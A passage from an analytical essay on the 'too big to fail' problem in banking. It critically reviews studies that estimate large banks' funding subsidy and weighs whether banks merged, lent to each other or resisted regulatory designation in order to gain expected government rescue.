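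Jacewitz and Pogach compared two deposit rates within the same bank. One account required a minimum of $25,000, which federal insurance covered in full. The other required $100,000, and much of that money could exceed the insurance limit at the time. Both accounts came with the same branches and service, so the extra interest on the larger one should mainly reflect the risk of losing uninsured money. Between 2006 and 2008, this extra interest was 39 basis points lower at banks with more than $200 billion in assets than at smaller banks. The large banks' discount disappeared when Congress raised the insurance limit to $250,000 in 2008.

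That disappearance is good evidence, because an ordinary advantage of size should have survived a change in insurance. But customers with large deposits may accept low interest in return for cheaper loans or other favours. Elliott points out that the study also found different rates for two sizes of deposit that were both fully insured, so those depositors didn't need a rescue. Some of the 39 basis points may therefore have been unrelated to expected support.

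### The banks' reply

Banks and researchers working for them have responded that big firms in every industry borrow more cheaply, though no one thinks the government guarantees them all. A 2013 study by Goldman Sachs, which has an interest in the answer, found that the six largest American banks paid only 6 basis points less to borrow than other banks between 1999 and mid-2007. Their advantage grew sharply in the crisis, then became a disadvantage for most of 2011 and 2012. The study attributed much of any advantage to large banks' bonds being easier to trade, and found that size lowered borrowing costs more for non-financial companies than for banks.

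Both halves of this argument are flawed. The comparison among banks did not adjust for risk, and the "other banks" were large enough that lenders might have expected support for them too. For companies outside finance, Goldman Sachs measured size by revenue instead of assets. A company with high revenue is often financially healthy, which would lower its borrowing costs anyway.

João Santos, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested the reply more carefully with bonds issued between 1985 and 2009. After he allowed for credit ratings, the five largest banks paid 41 basis points less than smaller ones. Among firms with similar ratings, size helped banks more than non-financial companies, by 16 basis points for A-rated firms and 92 for the safer AA-rated ones. The largest non-financial companies had the bigger advantage over their smaller competitors when all ratings were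 pooled, which seems to support the banks, but that comparison mixes firms of very different risk.

The formula implies that a guarantee is worth less to a safer bank, so the larger figure for AA-rated firms is puzzling. This may be partly because rating agencies give a bank a higher rating when they expect a rescue, so an AA-rated bank may be weaker on its own than an AA-rated manufacturer. The 92 basis points is not a precise measure of public support, but Santos's test counters the claim that large banks get only the borrowing advantage that every large company gets.

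When Acharya and colleagues added non-financial companies to their sample, size still lowered spreads more in finance. The effect remained when they accounted for how easily each bond traded. Even a study by the consultants Lester and Kumar, which a bank trade group paid for, largely reproduced the earlier results for the years through 2010. Their disagreement with the earlier studies is mostly about the years after 2010.

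### Credit ratings with and without support

Researchers also estimate the borrowing advantage from credit ratings. Some rating agencies publish two grades for a bank, one for its strength on its own and one that counts the help it might receive. The gap between the two is called the ratings uplift, and researchers look up how much less borrowers with the higher grade usually pay. If bonds with the stand-alone grade have typically carried a spread of 150 basis points and bonds with the supported grade a spread of 90, the estimated advantage is 60 basis points.

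Ueda and di Mauro used this method on about 800 banks in many countries and found an average advantage of 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and 80 at the end of 2009. These averages are high for a group in which most banks were probably not too big to fail. One reason may be that many governments outside the United States have usually rescued small banks as well as large ones. Bertrand Rime, in an earlier study covering 1999 to 2003, found that large banks with weak finances gained between 30 and 80 basis points, while large banks with strong finances gained at most 20. The formula predicts this difference, because help is worth more to a bank that is more likely to need it.

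The method depends on investors agreeing with the agencies, and the evidence on that conflicts. Goldman Sachs found that investors usually priced the largest American banks' bonds as if Moody's had rated them two notches lower. Keppo and Yang, who compared ratings with banks' actual funding costs from 1990 to 2011, found that investors gave more weight to expected support than to a bank's own strength. An uplift can also include possible help from a parent company or a rich shareholder, in which case the method overstates government support.

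Ratings have an advantage over size because an agency can consider a bank's connections and the services it provides, not just its assets. The rating itself can also lower a bank's borrowing costs, because investors who trust an agency that expects a rescue will lend at a lower rate even if the government would in fact let the bank fail.

### Models built on share prices and default insurance

Another method compares the market for credit default swaps with the stock market. A credit default swap works like insurance on a bank's debt. It pays only if the bank fails and its creditors are left with losses, so its price should reflect p × L × (1 − g). Shareholders usually lose most of their money whether or not the government saves the creditors, so the swings in a bank's share price give a rough estimate of p, the chance of failure before any help.

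Suppose share prices imply that creditors would need 120 basis points to cover expected losses without a rescue, but swaps on the bank's debt cost only 30. The 90-point gap is the funding advantage, and the implied chance of a rescue is 90/120, or 75 percent. Researchers estimate the chance of failure from share prices using the economist Robert Merton's model, which treats a company's shares as a claim on whatever its assets are worth above its debts.

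The method assumes that traders in shares and in swaps see the same risks and demand the same reward for bearing them, so it would mistake any other difference between the markets for a guarantee. It also assumes that shareholders gain nothing from an expected rescue. The 1984 event study suggests that they do gain, and a study by Tsesmelidakis and Merton that used the same method estimated that shareholders captured about a third of the subsidy during the crisis. The estimates also vary with small choices in the model. Schweikhard and Tsesmelidakis obtained results ranging from 10 to 350 basis points for the crisis years.

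The International Monetary Fund used both ratings and market models in 2014. Its estimates for systemically important banks, in basis points, show how far two reasonable methods can differ:

| Banks and method | Before the crisis | During the crisis | End of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ratings | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| United States, shares and swaps | 5 to 10 | 90 | 15 |
| Euro area, ratings | 20 | 80 | 60 |
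| Euro area, shares and swaps | 5 to 10 | 45 | 70 |

For American banks, the two methods give similar estimates of the borrowing advantage in calm years, but their estimates for the crisis differ by a factor of three. This is partly because the ratings method used average yields from past years, which don't reflect a sudden rise in the price of risk. For the euro area, one method shows a larger advantage during the crisis, and the other shows a larger one at the end of 2013.

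Gandhi and Lustig looked for evidence of the guarantee in share returns alone. Investors normally require a higher return on a share that could lose most of its value in a disaster. If they expect a government to limit that loss at the largest banks, they will pay more for those banks' shares and accept a lower return. Gandhi and Lustig found that investors seemed to underprice the risk of disaster at large banks, and attributed this to expected bailouts. The evidence is indirect, because a rescue could raise share prices either by making debt cheaper or by sparing shareholders from losses. Siegert and Willison note that the approach gives no figure for the subsidy.

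### Why the totals differ so much

Published totals differ partly because the value of a guarantee changes over time, so estimates for 2006 and 2009 can differ and both be right. For a group of banks with $10 trillion of uninsured debt, lenders in a quiet year might see a 0.1 percent chance of failure, a 40 percent loss and a 75 percent chance of rescue. The expected rescue would then lower the banks' borrowing costs by 3 basis points, or $3 billion. In a crisis, lenders might see a 3 percent chance of failure, a 60 percent loss and a 90 percent chance of rescue, which would raise the reduction to 162 basis points, or $162 billion.

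Studies that compare banks with one another will tend to understate the value of the guarantee if the smaller banks have some protection of their own. In the first example, lenders thought the large bank had a 75 percent chance of rescue and charged it 30 basis points. If they give smaller banks a 50 percent chance, those banks pay 60. The large bank then pays 30 basis points less than the smaller banks, but 90 less than it would with no chance of rescue.

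Some of the differences between estimates come purely from method. Noss and Sowerbutts, at the Bank of England, estimated the subsidy to large British banks in two ways. For 2007, the ratings method gave less than £5 billion, while a model of the public money that failing banks would need gave £45 billion. By 2009 the figures were more than £120 billion and £150 billion. The consultancy Oxera used a similar model for 2010 and got £5.9 billion. Noss and Sowerbutts assumed that the government would step in as soon as the banks' losses passed a threshold, while Oxera assumed that it would act only if losses were still that large at the end of the year. Both models also assume that a rescue is certain, and they count all the capital a government puts in, some of which it may later get back.

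Elliott also objects that nearly all published figures are gross, meaning they do not subtract the extra regulatory costs that large banks bear. By 2014 the largest American banks faced capital requirements, insurance fees and other rules that smaller banks did not, and he put the quantifiable cost of these at up to 24 basis points. A large bank might therefore borrow cheaply and still have no overall advantage over its rivals. This matters more for concerns about unfair competition than for concerns that lenders have stopped paying attention to risk, because an extra fee that does not depend on risk gives a bank no reason to be careful.

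Every method, even those likely to err in opposite directions, shows that the largest banks had some borrowing advantage before and during the crisis. The advantage is therefore much more certain than any estimate of its total value. For American banks in the calm years before 2008, the lower estimates of 5 to 10 basis points are at least as believable as the higher ones, because lenders then saw little chance that these banks would fail.

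### Whether protected banks take more risk

When lenders barely charge a bank more for taking more risk, they remove one of the main checks on it. Acharya and colleagues found that most financial firms paid more to borrow as they moved closer to default, but the largest firms' spreads hardly responded. Anginer presented this research to a Senate subcommittee in July 2014 (*Written Testimony of Deniz Anginer*). A later version of *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) confirmed that before the post-crisis reforms, large financial firms' spreads responded less to risk than those of small financial firms or of large companies in other industries. It found no such difference by size after 2012.

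If a protected bank takes more risk, the size of its advantage becomes harder to define. Suppose a cautious bank without protection has a 2 percent chance of failing and pays a spread of 120 basis points. An otherwise identical bank with a 75 percent chance of rescue doubles its risk to 4 percent and pays 60. The difference between the two spreads is 60 basis points. At the cautious bank's level of risk, the guarantee would lower the protected bank's spread by 90 basis points. At the risk the protected bank has chosen, it lowers the spread by 180, so the government should expect to pay 1.8 cents a year per dollar of debt. Siegert and Willison draw the same distinction with profits, and note that the bank gains less from the guarantee than the government can expect to lose. The difference is wasted on risks that would not have been worth taking without the guarantee.

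Direct evidence on banks' behaviour is harder to find. Afonso, Santos and Traina found that banks with a larger ratings uplift later had more bad loans between 2007 and 2013. For the average bank in their sample, expected government support raised the ratio of bad loans by up to 8 percent. This fits moral hazard, but the study covers a crisis period, when rating agencies may have expected more help for banks that already looked likely to need it.

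According to Acharya and colleagues, most research finds that guarantees lead banks to take more risk, but some studies find the reverse. Cheap funding makes a bank more profitable, and owners who expect years of good profits have more to lose if the bank fails. Regulators may also watch a protected bank more closely. Either effect could outweigh the incentive to take more risk, especially at a healthy bank, which has more future profits to protect than a bank near failure.

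Researchers can test the effect of a guarantee more sharply when a bank loses it, because they can compare the bank's behaviour before and after. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler studied German savings banks that had lost their state guarantees, and Acharya and colleagues list that study among those linking guarantees to greater risk-taking. But a state guarantee is a firmer promise than an expected rescue, so losing one may change a bank's lending more than creditors' growing doubt that a rescue will come.

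## Whether banks grew in order to be protected

A bank that grew for ordinary business reasons would have borrowed as cheaply as one that grew in order to be rescued, so evidence of intent has to come from bankers' choices rather than from the funding advantage. If a bank paid unusually high prices for acquisitions that carried it past the size at which lenders expect a rescue, it may have been buying protection. Internal documents, such as board papers that counted a likely rescue among the benefits of a merger, would be more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them and a careful executive would not write them. Researchers can also look at what firms do when protected status starts to cost them money. A firm that fights to lose the status probably valued it at less than the cost.

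Most of the evidence comes from mergers, which put a price on growth.

### The price of passing $100 billion

In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2011) examined 406 mergers between publicly traded American banking companies, announced from 1991 through 2004. A buyer usually has to offer more than the market price of the target's shares, and the difference is the merger premium. If a bank's shares are worth $1 billion and a buyer pays $1.3 billion, the premium is $300 million, or 30 percent. News of a deal often leaks and raises the target's share price early, so they calculated the premium from prices five and twenty trading days before the announcement.

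American regulators had never published a size at which a bank became too big to fail, so the two economists had to assume one. They tried several, including $150 billion and $200 billion of assets and a range of stock market values, and settled on $100 billion of assets. Trying several lines makes it more likely that one will fit the data by chance. In eight deals, two banks below $100 billion formed one above it:

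| Year | Buyer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Chemical Banking | Manufacturers Hanover |
| 1991 | NCNB | C&S/Sovran |
| 1995 | First Union | First Fidelity |
| 1995 | NBD Bancorp | First Chicago |
| 1995 | Wells Fargo | First Interstate |
| 1998 | Washington Mutual | H.F. Ahmanson |
| 1998 | Norwest | Wells Fargo |
| 2000 | Firstar | U.S. Bancorp |

Brewer and Jagtiani compared these deals with mergers that left the combined bank below $100 billion. They controlled for both banks' growth, the swings in their profits, how highly investors valued them, the buyer's capital, the relative size of the two banks, the region and year of the deal, and whether both banks were headquartered in the same state. Passing $100 billion added about $2.8 billion to the premium in a typical acquisition. Buyers already above $100 billion paid nothing extra for a smaller bank, as expected if they were already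 protected.

However, the buyer also paid about $3.3 billion extra when both banks were already above the line and neither had any status to gain. This is probably because a 30 percent premium is far more money on a big bank than on a small one. The average target in the eight deals had $63 billion in assets, compared with $3 billion for targets in the mergers that stayed below the line.

Brewer and Jagtiani therefore repeated the analysis with premiums measured as percentages. The extra payment in deals between two very large banks was no longer statistically reliable. The extra payment for passing $100 billion was 19 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a result this strong almost one time in ten if passing $100 billion made no difference. When they defined protected banks as the eleven largest instead of those above $100 billion, the extra payment fell to 3 percentage points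 and they could not distinguish it from zero.

The percentage results also depend on the kind of deal. In a merger of equals, two banks of similar size combine, and the target's executives often accept a lower price in return for a share of the power. Mergers of equals that passed the line had premiums about 6 points lower than those that stayed below it, according to the regression. Shareholders could still have benefited from protection in these deals, because both groups keep a stake in the new bank and can share the benefit without a high price. But the evidence of overpaying comes from only some of the eight deals.

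### What the $15 billion measures

From the dollar results, Brewer and Jagtiani estimated that buyers in the eight deals paid at least $15 billion extra to pass the $100 billion line. That is about two-thirds of the $23.2 billion of premiums in those deals, based on share prices twenty days before the announcement. With prices from five days before, the estimate rises to $23.8 billion, slightly more than the entire premium. This would mean that the buyers would have paid nothing above the market price if their deals had stayed below $100 billion, but buyers in smaller deals paid an average of 29 percent above it. The five-day estimate must therefore be too high, and the $15 billion estimate may be too, because it comes from the same method.

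Brewer and Jagtiani consider the $15 billion a lower bound on the value of protection, because it counts only what the targets' shareholders received. The buyers' shareholders, bondholders and uninsured depositors may also have gained, and investors who guessed which banks would become targets may have bid up those banks' shares long before the deals.

A rough calculation gives some reason to doubt that cheaper borrowing explains the whole $15 billion. That sum comes to about $1.9 billion a deal, and the average combined bank had about $136 billion in assets. If uninsured debt funded half of those assets and protection lowered the cost of that debt by 10 basis points, the higher of the estimates for American banks in calm years, the bank would save $68 million a year. At ten times the yearly saving, protection would be worth about $0.7 billion. The saving would have to be 28 basis points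 to justify the full $1.9 billion. The guarantee is worth most in a crisis, so a buyer might reasonably pay more for it than calm-year savings suggest, but cheaper borrowing alone probably does not account for the whole estimate.

Brewer and Jagtiani had acknowledged other explanations in an earlier version of their paper, *How Much Would Banks Be Willing to Pay to Become "Too-Big-to-Fail"* (2007), which counted nine deals and $14 billion. They wrote that a bank might pay to become a major player in its industry and control its own fate through greater market power and political influence. They repeated this caveat in 2011, while arguing that their regression had allowed for the ordinary advantages of size. But the same merger that takes a bank past $100 billion also increases its market power and political influence, so the price cannot show whether the buyer wanted these or too-big-to-fail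 status.

### What shareholders and lenders thought

A bank's managers can be wrong about what a merger is worth. Brewer and Jagtiani therefore ran an event study covering the day before each announcement to the day after. The average abnormal changes, in percent, were:

| Merger | Target's shares | Buyer's shares | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed $100 billion | +14.9 | −0.2 | +5.6 |
| Buyer already above | +10.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
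| Both already above | +10.7 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Stayed below | +13.7 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

Investors clearly preferred the eight deals to the others. After allowing for the banks' other characteristics, passing the line raised combined value by about 5 percentage points, though again chance could produce such a result almost one time in ten. Nearly all the gain went to the targets' shareholders. This is consistent with several banks wanting protection and bidding until the winner had handed over most of the protection's value.

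Expected cost savings would have moved share prices in the same way. Chemical and Manufacturers Hanover were both based in New York, and Wells Fargo and First Interstate in California, so each pair could close overlapping branches. The regression accounted for banks with headquarters in the same state, but it would have missed overlap between banks based in different states. Washington Mutual, for example, was based in Seattle but already had a large business in California when it bought Ahmanson there.

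In *Incentives for Banking Megamergers* (2000), the economist Edward Kane examined the largest bank mergers of 1991 to 1998. He found that the shares of giant American banks rose when they announced acquisitions, although a buyer's shares usually fall or stay flat. They rose more when the bank bought a competitor in its own state. Kane suspected that these banks hoped to become so large or complex that the systemic risk exception in the 1991 law would cover them. But the extra gain from buying a local rival points to market power or cost savings, since a government's willingness to rescue a bank hardly depends on which state its latest acquisition was in.

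Kane's result also seems to conflict with the 2 percent loss that Brewer and Jagtiani found for buyers already above $100 billion, but the two studies cover different deals. Kane counted only mergers that enlarged one of the twelve largest banks by at least half, while Brewer and Jagtiani included many small purchases by large banks.

Bond prices are better evidence of expected rescues, because a rescue mainly protects lenders. María Penas and Haluk Unal studied bank mergers from 1991 to 1998 and grouped the buyers by size. According to Brewer and Jagtiani, the banks that gained were medium-sized, larger than the small banks but with less than 2 percent of the banking industry's assets. When a medium-sized bank bought another bank, its existing bondholders earned higher returns and it could borrow more cheaply afterwards. Mergers by small banks and by the very largest brought little change.

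A guarantee explains this pattern well. Even after a merger, a small bank is still too small to be rescued, and a giant bank already expects a rescue, so only the banks in between move closer to protection. Penas and Unal thought better diversification also played a part. Diversification could explain why bondholders gained, but it would explain the whole pattern only if it helped middle-sized banks much more than small ones.

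Brewer and Jagtiani used the same bond data, so their result adds little independent support. They found that buyers that passed $100 billion could issue new bonds at spreads about 18 basis points lower than before. They found no change for buyers already above that size. Their comparison of bonds issued before and after a merger adjusts only for the buyer's size before the deal, so some of the 18 basis points may come from ordinary benefits of being bigger, such as bonds that are easier to resell.

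These bond studies are good evidence that lenders valued the mergers partly for the protection they brought. They are weaker evidence that banks merged to get that protection, because a bank that merged to cut costs would have received the same cheaper loans.

### European buyers and the rescues of 2008

Molyneux, Schaeck and Zhou (2014), in *‘Too Systemically Important to Fail’ in Banking*, asked whether governments later rescued the European banks that had overpaid for mergers. They studied 162 acquisitions by 54 banks in nine countries between 1997 and 2007. They estimated what each buyer should have paid, given the target's market power, profitability, capital, growth, business and home country, and treated part of any overpayment as the price of protection. This method did not require them to assume a size at which protection began.

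If the model predicts a premium of 25 percent and the buyer pays 40, the statistical method divides the 15-point difference into random error and a component that can never fall below zero. Molyneux and colleagues call the second part the safety-net subsidy. Banks with a larger total subsidy across all their acquisitions were more likely to have needed a rescue in 2008 or 2009. The link held for domestic and cross-border deals, and for purchases of banks and of other financial firms.

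Calling the measure a "safety-net subsidy" assumes much of what the study was meant to show. A buyer may appear to overpay because it bid recklessly against rivals, or because it knew something good about the target that the model left out. Molyneux and colleagues found that their measure rose with a bank's size, complexity and connections to other banks, as it should if it captured protection, but only mildly. Société Générale and HSBC appeared to have paid the most for protection, yet HSBC came through the crisis without taking capital from the British government.

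The comparison with rescued banks has a further weakness. It included more than 4,300 unrescued banks, but only 54 banks had made any of the acquisitions in the sample. Nearly all the unrescued banks therefore had no measured subsidy because they had made no acquisitions. Buyers tend to be large, and governments rescued mostly large banks, but the main test controlled for each country's supervision and deposit insurance without controlling for the bank's own size. Molyneux and colleagues got similar results using the average subsidy per deal instead of the total, but this does not remove the difference between banks that made acquisitions and banks that made none.

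They also tested whether buyers' shares began to move more closely with those of other banks in their country, and found no clear relationship between this change and the subsidy. If banks had bought others to share their rivals' risks and be rescued together, as in the "too many to fail" model, one would expect some increase in this correlation. The sample had only 86 observations, though, and they doubt that such correlations measure systemic risk well.

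The European evidence therefore supports a link between large acquisitions and later rescues, but it does not establish that the buyers wanted to be rescued. A bank might have needed help because its acquisitions turned out badly.

### Other reasons to merge

American banks merged about 510 times a year between 1990 and 1998, up from 345 a year in the 1980s, according to Brewer, Jackson and colleagues in *The price of bank mergers in the 1990s*. The desire for protection cannot explain most of these deals. Only eight of the 406 mergers in Brewer and Jagtiani's sample took a bank past $100 billion, and that sample left out the many small banks without publicly traded shares.

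A change in the law explains much of the wave. Federal and state rules had long kept most banks from expanding freely across state lines. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let bank holding companies buy banks in any state from September 1995, and let banks in different states merge into one from June 1997. Six of the eight deals that passed $100 billion came after Congress approved the act. Brewer and colleagues found that merger prices rose after the act, possibly because more buyers could bid for each bank. Banks in the Southeast had previously sold for more than banks elsewhere, apparently because regional agreements shielded them from outside competition, but this difference disappeared after the act.

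Deregulation explains why banks could grow in the 1990s, but not what they hoped to gain by growing. Carow and Kane (2001), in *Event-Study Evidence of the Value of Relaxing Longstanding Regulatory Restraints on Banks*, describe a fear that removing limits on very large institutions would let them build market power and collect larger safety-net subsidies. A bank could have wanted both national branches and protection.

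Diversification is another possible motive. A bank that lends only in Texas suffers when oil prices collapse, and buying a bank in Ohio spreads the risk. George Benston, William Hunter and Larry Wall used merger prices from the 1980s to test whether buyers wanted to diversify or to exploit deposit insurance. A bank trying to exploit the insurance would pay more for a target that made the buyer's profits riskier, because the insurer would bear part of any large loss, while a bank trying to diversify would pay more for a target whose profits rose and fell at different times from its own. They concluded that most buyers wanted to diversify.

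Brewer and Jagtiani adapted this method and found some support for the same motive, diversification, among the largest banks. When both banks were already above $100 billion, the buyer paid less for a target whose profits moved closely with its own. This does not rule out a wish for protection, because a banker might want both a lower chance of failure and lenders who expect a rescue if the bank fails anyway.

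Executives may also gain from mergers that do not benefit their shareholders. Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen found that bank mergers from 1986 to 1995 usually raised the chief executive's pay, even when the buyer's share price fell, mainly because larger banks pay more. About half of mergers between American financial firms reduce their combined value, according to *Deal size, bid premium, and gains in bank mergers* (2007), and an executive who wanted a bigger bank might accept such a deal. Molyneux and colleagues found no link between European chief executives' cash bonuses and the premiums they paid in the 54 deals with pay data. Pay is also a poor explanation for the eight American deals that passed $100 billion, because investors thought those deals increased the banks' combined value.

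### Whether big banks are cheaper to run

Bankers usually say they merge to save money. Two merged banks need only one head office and one computer system, and can spread the cost over more customers. A bank has economies of scale if its total costs rise more slowly than its amount of business. Devos, Krishnamurthy and Narayanan (2016), in *Efficiency and Market Power Gains in Bank Megamergers*, used analysts' forecasts to study very large bank mergers and found that cost efficiency improved on average. The improvement appeared only in deals that took a bank into new markets.

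Economists disagree about how much of large banks' apparent cost advantage comes from the expectation of a rescue. Suppose a bank with $100 billion in assets owes $90 billion at 3 percent and spends $2 billion a year on staff, buildings and computers. Its yearly costs are $4.7 billion, or 4.7 percent of assets. A bank ten times as large has ten times the debt and other expenses, but it borrows at 2.7 percent because lenders expect a rescue. Its yearly costs are $44.3 billion, or 4.43 percent of assets. The large bank looks more efficient, but it uses just as much labour and equipment per dollar of assets, and its costs would also be 4.7 percent of assets if it borrowed at 3 percent.

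Joseph Hughes and Loretta Mester found that American banks, including the biggest, had large economies of scale that did not come from a too-big-to-fail subsidy. They argued that earlier researchers had missed these economies because large banks use their better diversification to take more risk. That risk adds costs, such as closer monitoring of loans, which look like inefficiency in a simple comparison. The economies appeared when Hughes and Mester allowed for banks' choice of risk, and remained when they assumed that the biggest banks paid the same funding costs as smaller ones.

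Richard Davies and Belinda Tracey studied an international sample of large banks and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the ratings uplift to estimate what each bank would have paid to borrow without expected support. Large banks seemed to have economies of scale, but they found no evidence of these after adjusting borrowing costs for the expected support.

The disagreement is about how to model a bank's costs and how much to add to them to offset the subsidy. Credit ratings can overstate government support, and too large an adjustment would hide real economies of scale. Hughes and Mester's model depends on inferring how much risk bank managers wanted to take, which nobody observes directly. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and Mester relied mainly on American data from 2007, when the funding advantage there was probably too small to account for large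 economies of scale. Davies and Tracey's sample included countries where governments gave banks stronger support.

Whether banks grew in order to be protected depends more on what bankers believed when they merged than on whether economies of scale existed. Executives who expected real savings had an ordinary reason to grow, even if later research shows that the savings came from cheaper debt. Proof that there were no economies of scale would weaken this explanation, but it would not show that the executives knew there were none.

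### When the official label became costly

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter requirements on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, half the threshold that Brewer and Jagtiani had used. Large banks had not faced these requirements in the 1990s. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could designate other financial companies as systemically important and put them under Federal Reserve supervision. Separate rules required the world's most important banks to hold extra capital. If firms had valued official recognition as a promise of rescue, they should have accepted some of these requirements to get it.

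Some banks plainly did not want to grow past $50 billion in assets, the threshold for the new rules. New York Community Bancorp stayed just below it for several years, partly by selling loans. Its managers evidently thought the rules would cost more than they would gain by growing. But few lenders can have expected a bank to be rescued just because it had passed that threshold, so the choice is weak evidence of how a bank many times larger valued its protection.

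The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued the following month, arguing that it did not threaten the financial system and that the new rules would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had ignored what the designation would cost the company. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent that day. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

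In 1984, investors bid up the shares of banks that a newspaper said the government would protect. In 2016, they bid up MetLife's shares after it got off the official list. These reactions are compatible because investors in 1984 expected the banks to get protection at no cost, while designation brought MetLife regulation and no promise of rescue. MetLife also had less to lose than a bank would, since insurers depend less on lenders who can withdraw their money overnight, and Acharya, Anginer and Warburton had found that the largest insurers had only a weak borrowing advantage.

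MetLife's lawsuit shows that it did not want the label, given the regulation that came with it. The company may still have wanted lenders to expect a government rescue, since they could expect one even without the label.

GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, had depended heavily on short-term borrowing and had issued government-guaranteed debt during the crisis. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the finance business, and by the time the council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half. Shrinking reduces both the cost of regulation and any real reason for a rescue, so GE Capital's decision is stronger evidence than a lawsuit that there was a limit to what a firm would accept to keep its protection. But regulation was only part of the motive. General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing, and its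 investors had come to distrust earnings from finance.

None of the largest American banks followed GE Capital's example, but they made smaller changes to lower their capital surcharges. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, turned away more than $100 billion of large deposits in 2015, partly to reduce its surcharge, and remained the country's largest bank. This suggests that the banks still found size worth its cost, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a possible rescue and how much from the profits of a large business.

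Some banks also cut back for only part of the year. Regulators based the international scores mainly on balance sheets at the end of December, which gave banks a reason to look smaller on that date. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks reduced several activities at the end of the year, and that banks with more to gain from a lower score reduced them more. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, writing for the Federal Reserve, found that the largest American banks reduced their derivatives contracts in the last quarter. This shows that the banks wanted lower surcharges, but not that they wanted to lose their protection, because a bank that cuts its contracts in December and rebuilds them in January is just as hard to close for the rest of the year.

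## Whether banks sought connections and political protection

A bank can become hard to close for reasons other than size. It may owe so much to other banks that its failure would cause theirs, or have enough allies in Congress that regulators hesitate to act. Banks could have sought either kind of protection, but they also lend to each other and lobby for ordinary business reasons.

### Why a bank might resemble the banks it lends to

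A cautious bank that lends to farmers should prefer to deal with banks that lend to other industries, so that a bad harvest does not hurt it twice. An expected rescue can reverse this preference. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's "too many to fail" model, a government rescues small banks that fail together but allows a small bank that fails alone to be sold.

*Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* (Elliott, Georg and Hazell, 2021) shows that owners can have the same preference even if nobody expects a rescue, because limited liability prevents a company's owners from losing more than they invested. Suppose bank A has lent to bank B, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and B's failure would cost A 10. If the two fail independently, B fails while A survives 9 percent of the time, so A's owners expect to lose 0.9. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, A's owners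 never bear that loss, because whenever B fails they have already lost everything. A's creditors bear it instead, and their expected loss from B's failure rises from 0.1 to 1. The two banks become more likely to fail at once, as in the "too many to fail" model.

Creditors who noticed this would charge A more interest. They have less reason to do so if they expect a government to rescue banks that fail together, so a guarantee can strengthen a motive that exists without it.

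Loans between banks can also spread the benefit of a guarantee. IESE Insight describes a model by the economists Tim Eisert and Christian Eufinger in which banks gain from "backdoor bailouts". If bank A has lent to bank B and the government rescues B, B can repay A, so A's creditors benefit from the rescue of a bank they never lent to. A therefore has a reason to lend more to other protected banks than its business requires.

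### Connections that grow without anyone seeking a rescue

*Network Hazard* (Erol, 2024) models how networks form when a government is expected to stop failures from spreading. Suppose firm A lends to firm B, and B lends to firm C. Without rescues, A has to worry about C, because C's failure could bring down B. If the government is expected to step in before the damage reaches B, A and B's other lenders can ignore C. B can then deal with more partners, and weaker ones, without losing business. In the model, firms become more interconnected and business concentrates in a few of them, which cancels the benefit of the rescues and leaves the whole system less resilient.

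In this account, firms stop checking on their partners' partners because they expect rescues, but none of them tries to become impossible to close. Expected rescues might therefore explain why a banking system has a few heavily connected banks at its centre, even if none of those banks wanted to be rescued.

*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) argues that bailouts can also make a bank more careful by protecting it from other banks' failures. For example, if lending carefully cuts a bank's own chance of failing from 10 percent to 5 percent, but other banks' failures have a separate 20 percent chance of bringing it down, then lending carefully raises its chance of survival from 72 percent to 76 percent, a gain of 4 points. If the government protects it from other banks' failures, the gain is 5 points, so the bank has more reason to be careful. In the paper's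 model, this effect matters most when contagion is likely and bailouts are not very generous to the banks that receive them.

### What German banks did

Elliott and colleagues tested whether banks lend to other banks like themselves. They used records of loans above €1.5 million from roughly 170 German commercial banks to about 230,000 firms between 2006 and 2014. For each pair of banks, they calculated a distance between the loan books. If one bank lends 10 to a steelmaker and nothing to a brewer, and another lends 6 to the steelmaker and 3 to the brewer, the differences are 4 and 3 and the distance is √(4² + 3²), or 5.

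Elliott and colleagues found that banks with similar loan books lent more to each other. According to the paper's introduction, net lending between a pair at the 75th percentile of similarity was about 31 percent, or €13.8 million, higher than between a pair at the 25th, but the detailed results give 26 percent. The pattern held when they left out regional banks, so it does not come only from neighbouring banks lending to the same local firms.

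The paper describes the relationship as significant in every version of the test, but in some versions it was not. The effect shrank in tests that compared each pair of banks only with itself over time. It was no longer distinguishable from zero when those tests also used the previous quarter's loans or grouped borrowers into 74 sectors. Similar banks tend to lend to each other, but the evidence that two banks lend more as they become more similar is mixed.

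Elliott and colleagues explain the pattern by limited liability, and the main regressions contain no measure of expected rescues. They do not claim to know whether banks choose partners whose loans resemble their own or choose loans that resemble their partners'. They also note that later work by Matthew Jackson and Agathe Pernoud produced similar behaviour in a model without limited liability.

### Ordinary reasons for the same ties

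Ties between financial firms are too common to need a special explanation. Jackson and Pernoud cite an estimate that 23 percent of bank holding companies' assets and 48 percent of their liabilities are with other financial intermediaries. A bank with spare cash lends it to a bank that needs cash. A bank that has made many fixed-rate loans may buy a derivative from a large dealer to protect itself against rising interest rates.

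Familiarity could explain the German pattern even if the banks never considered rescue. A bank that has lent to steelmakers for decades can judge another steel lender's loans better than a shipping lender's. Such knowledge changes slowly, which would also explain why the effect weakened when Elliott and colleagues followed the same pairs of banks over time. A need for overnight cash is a less likely explanation, since the loans between banks lasted more than a year on average.

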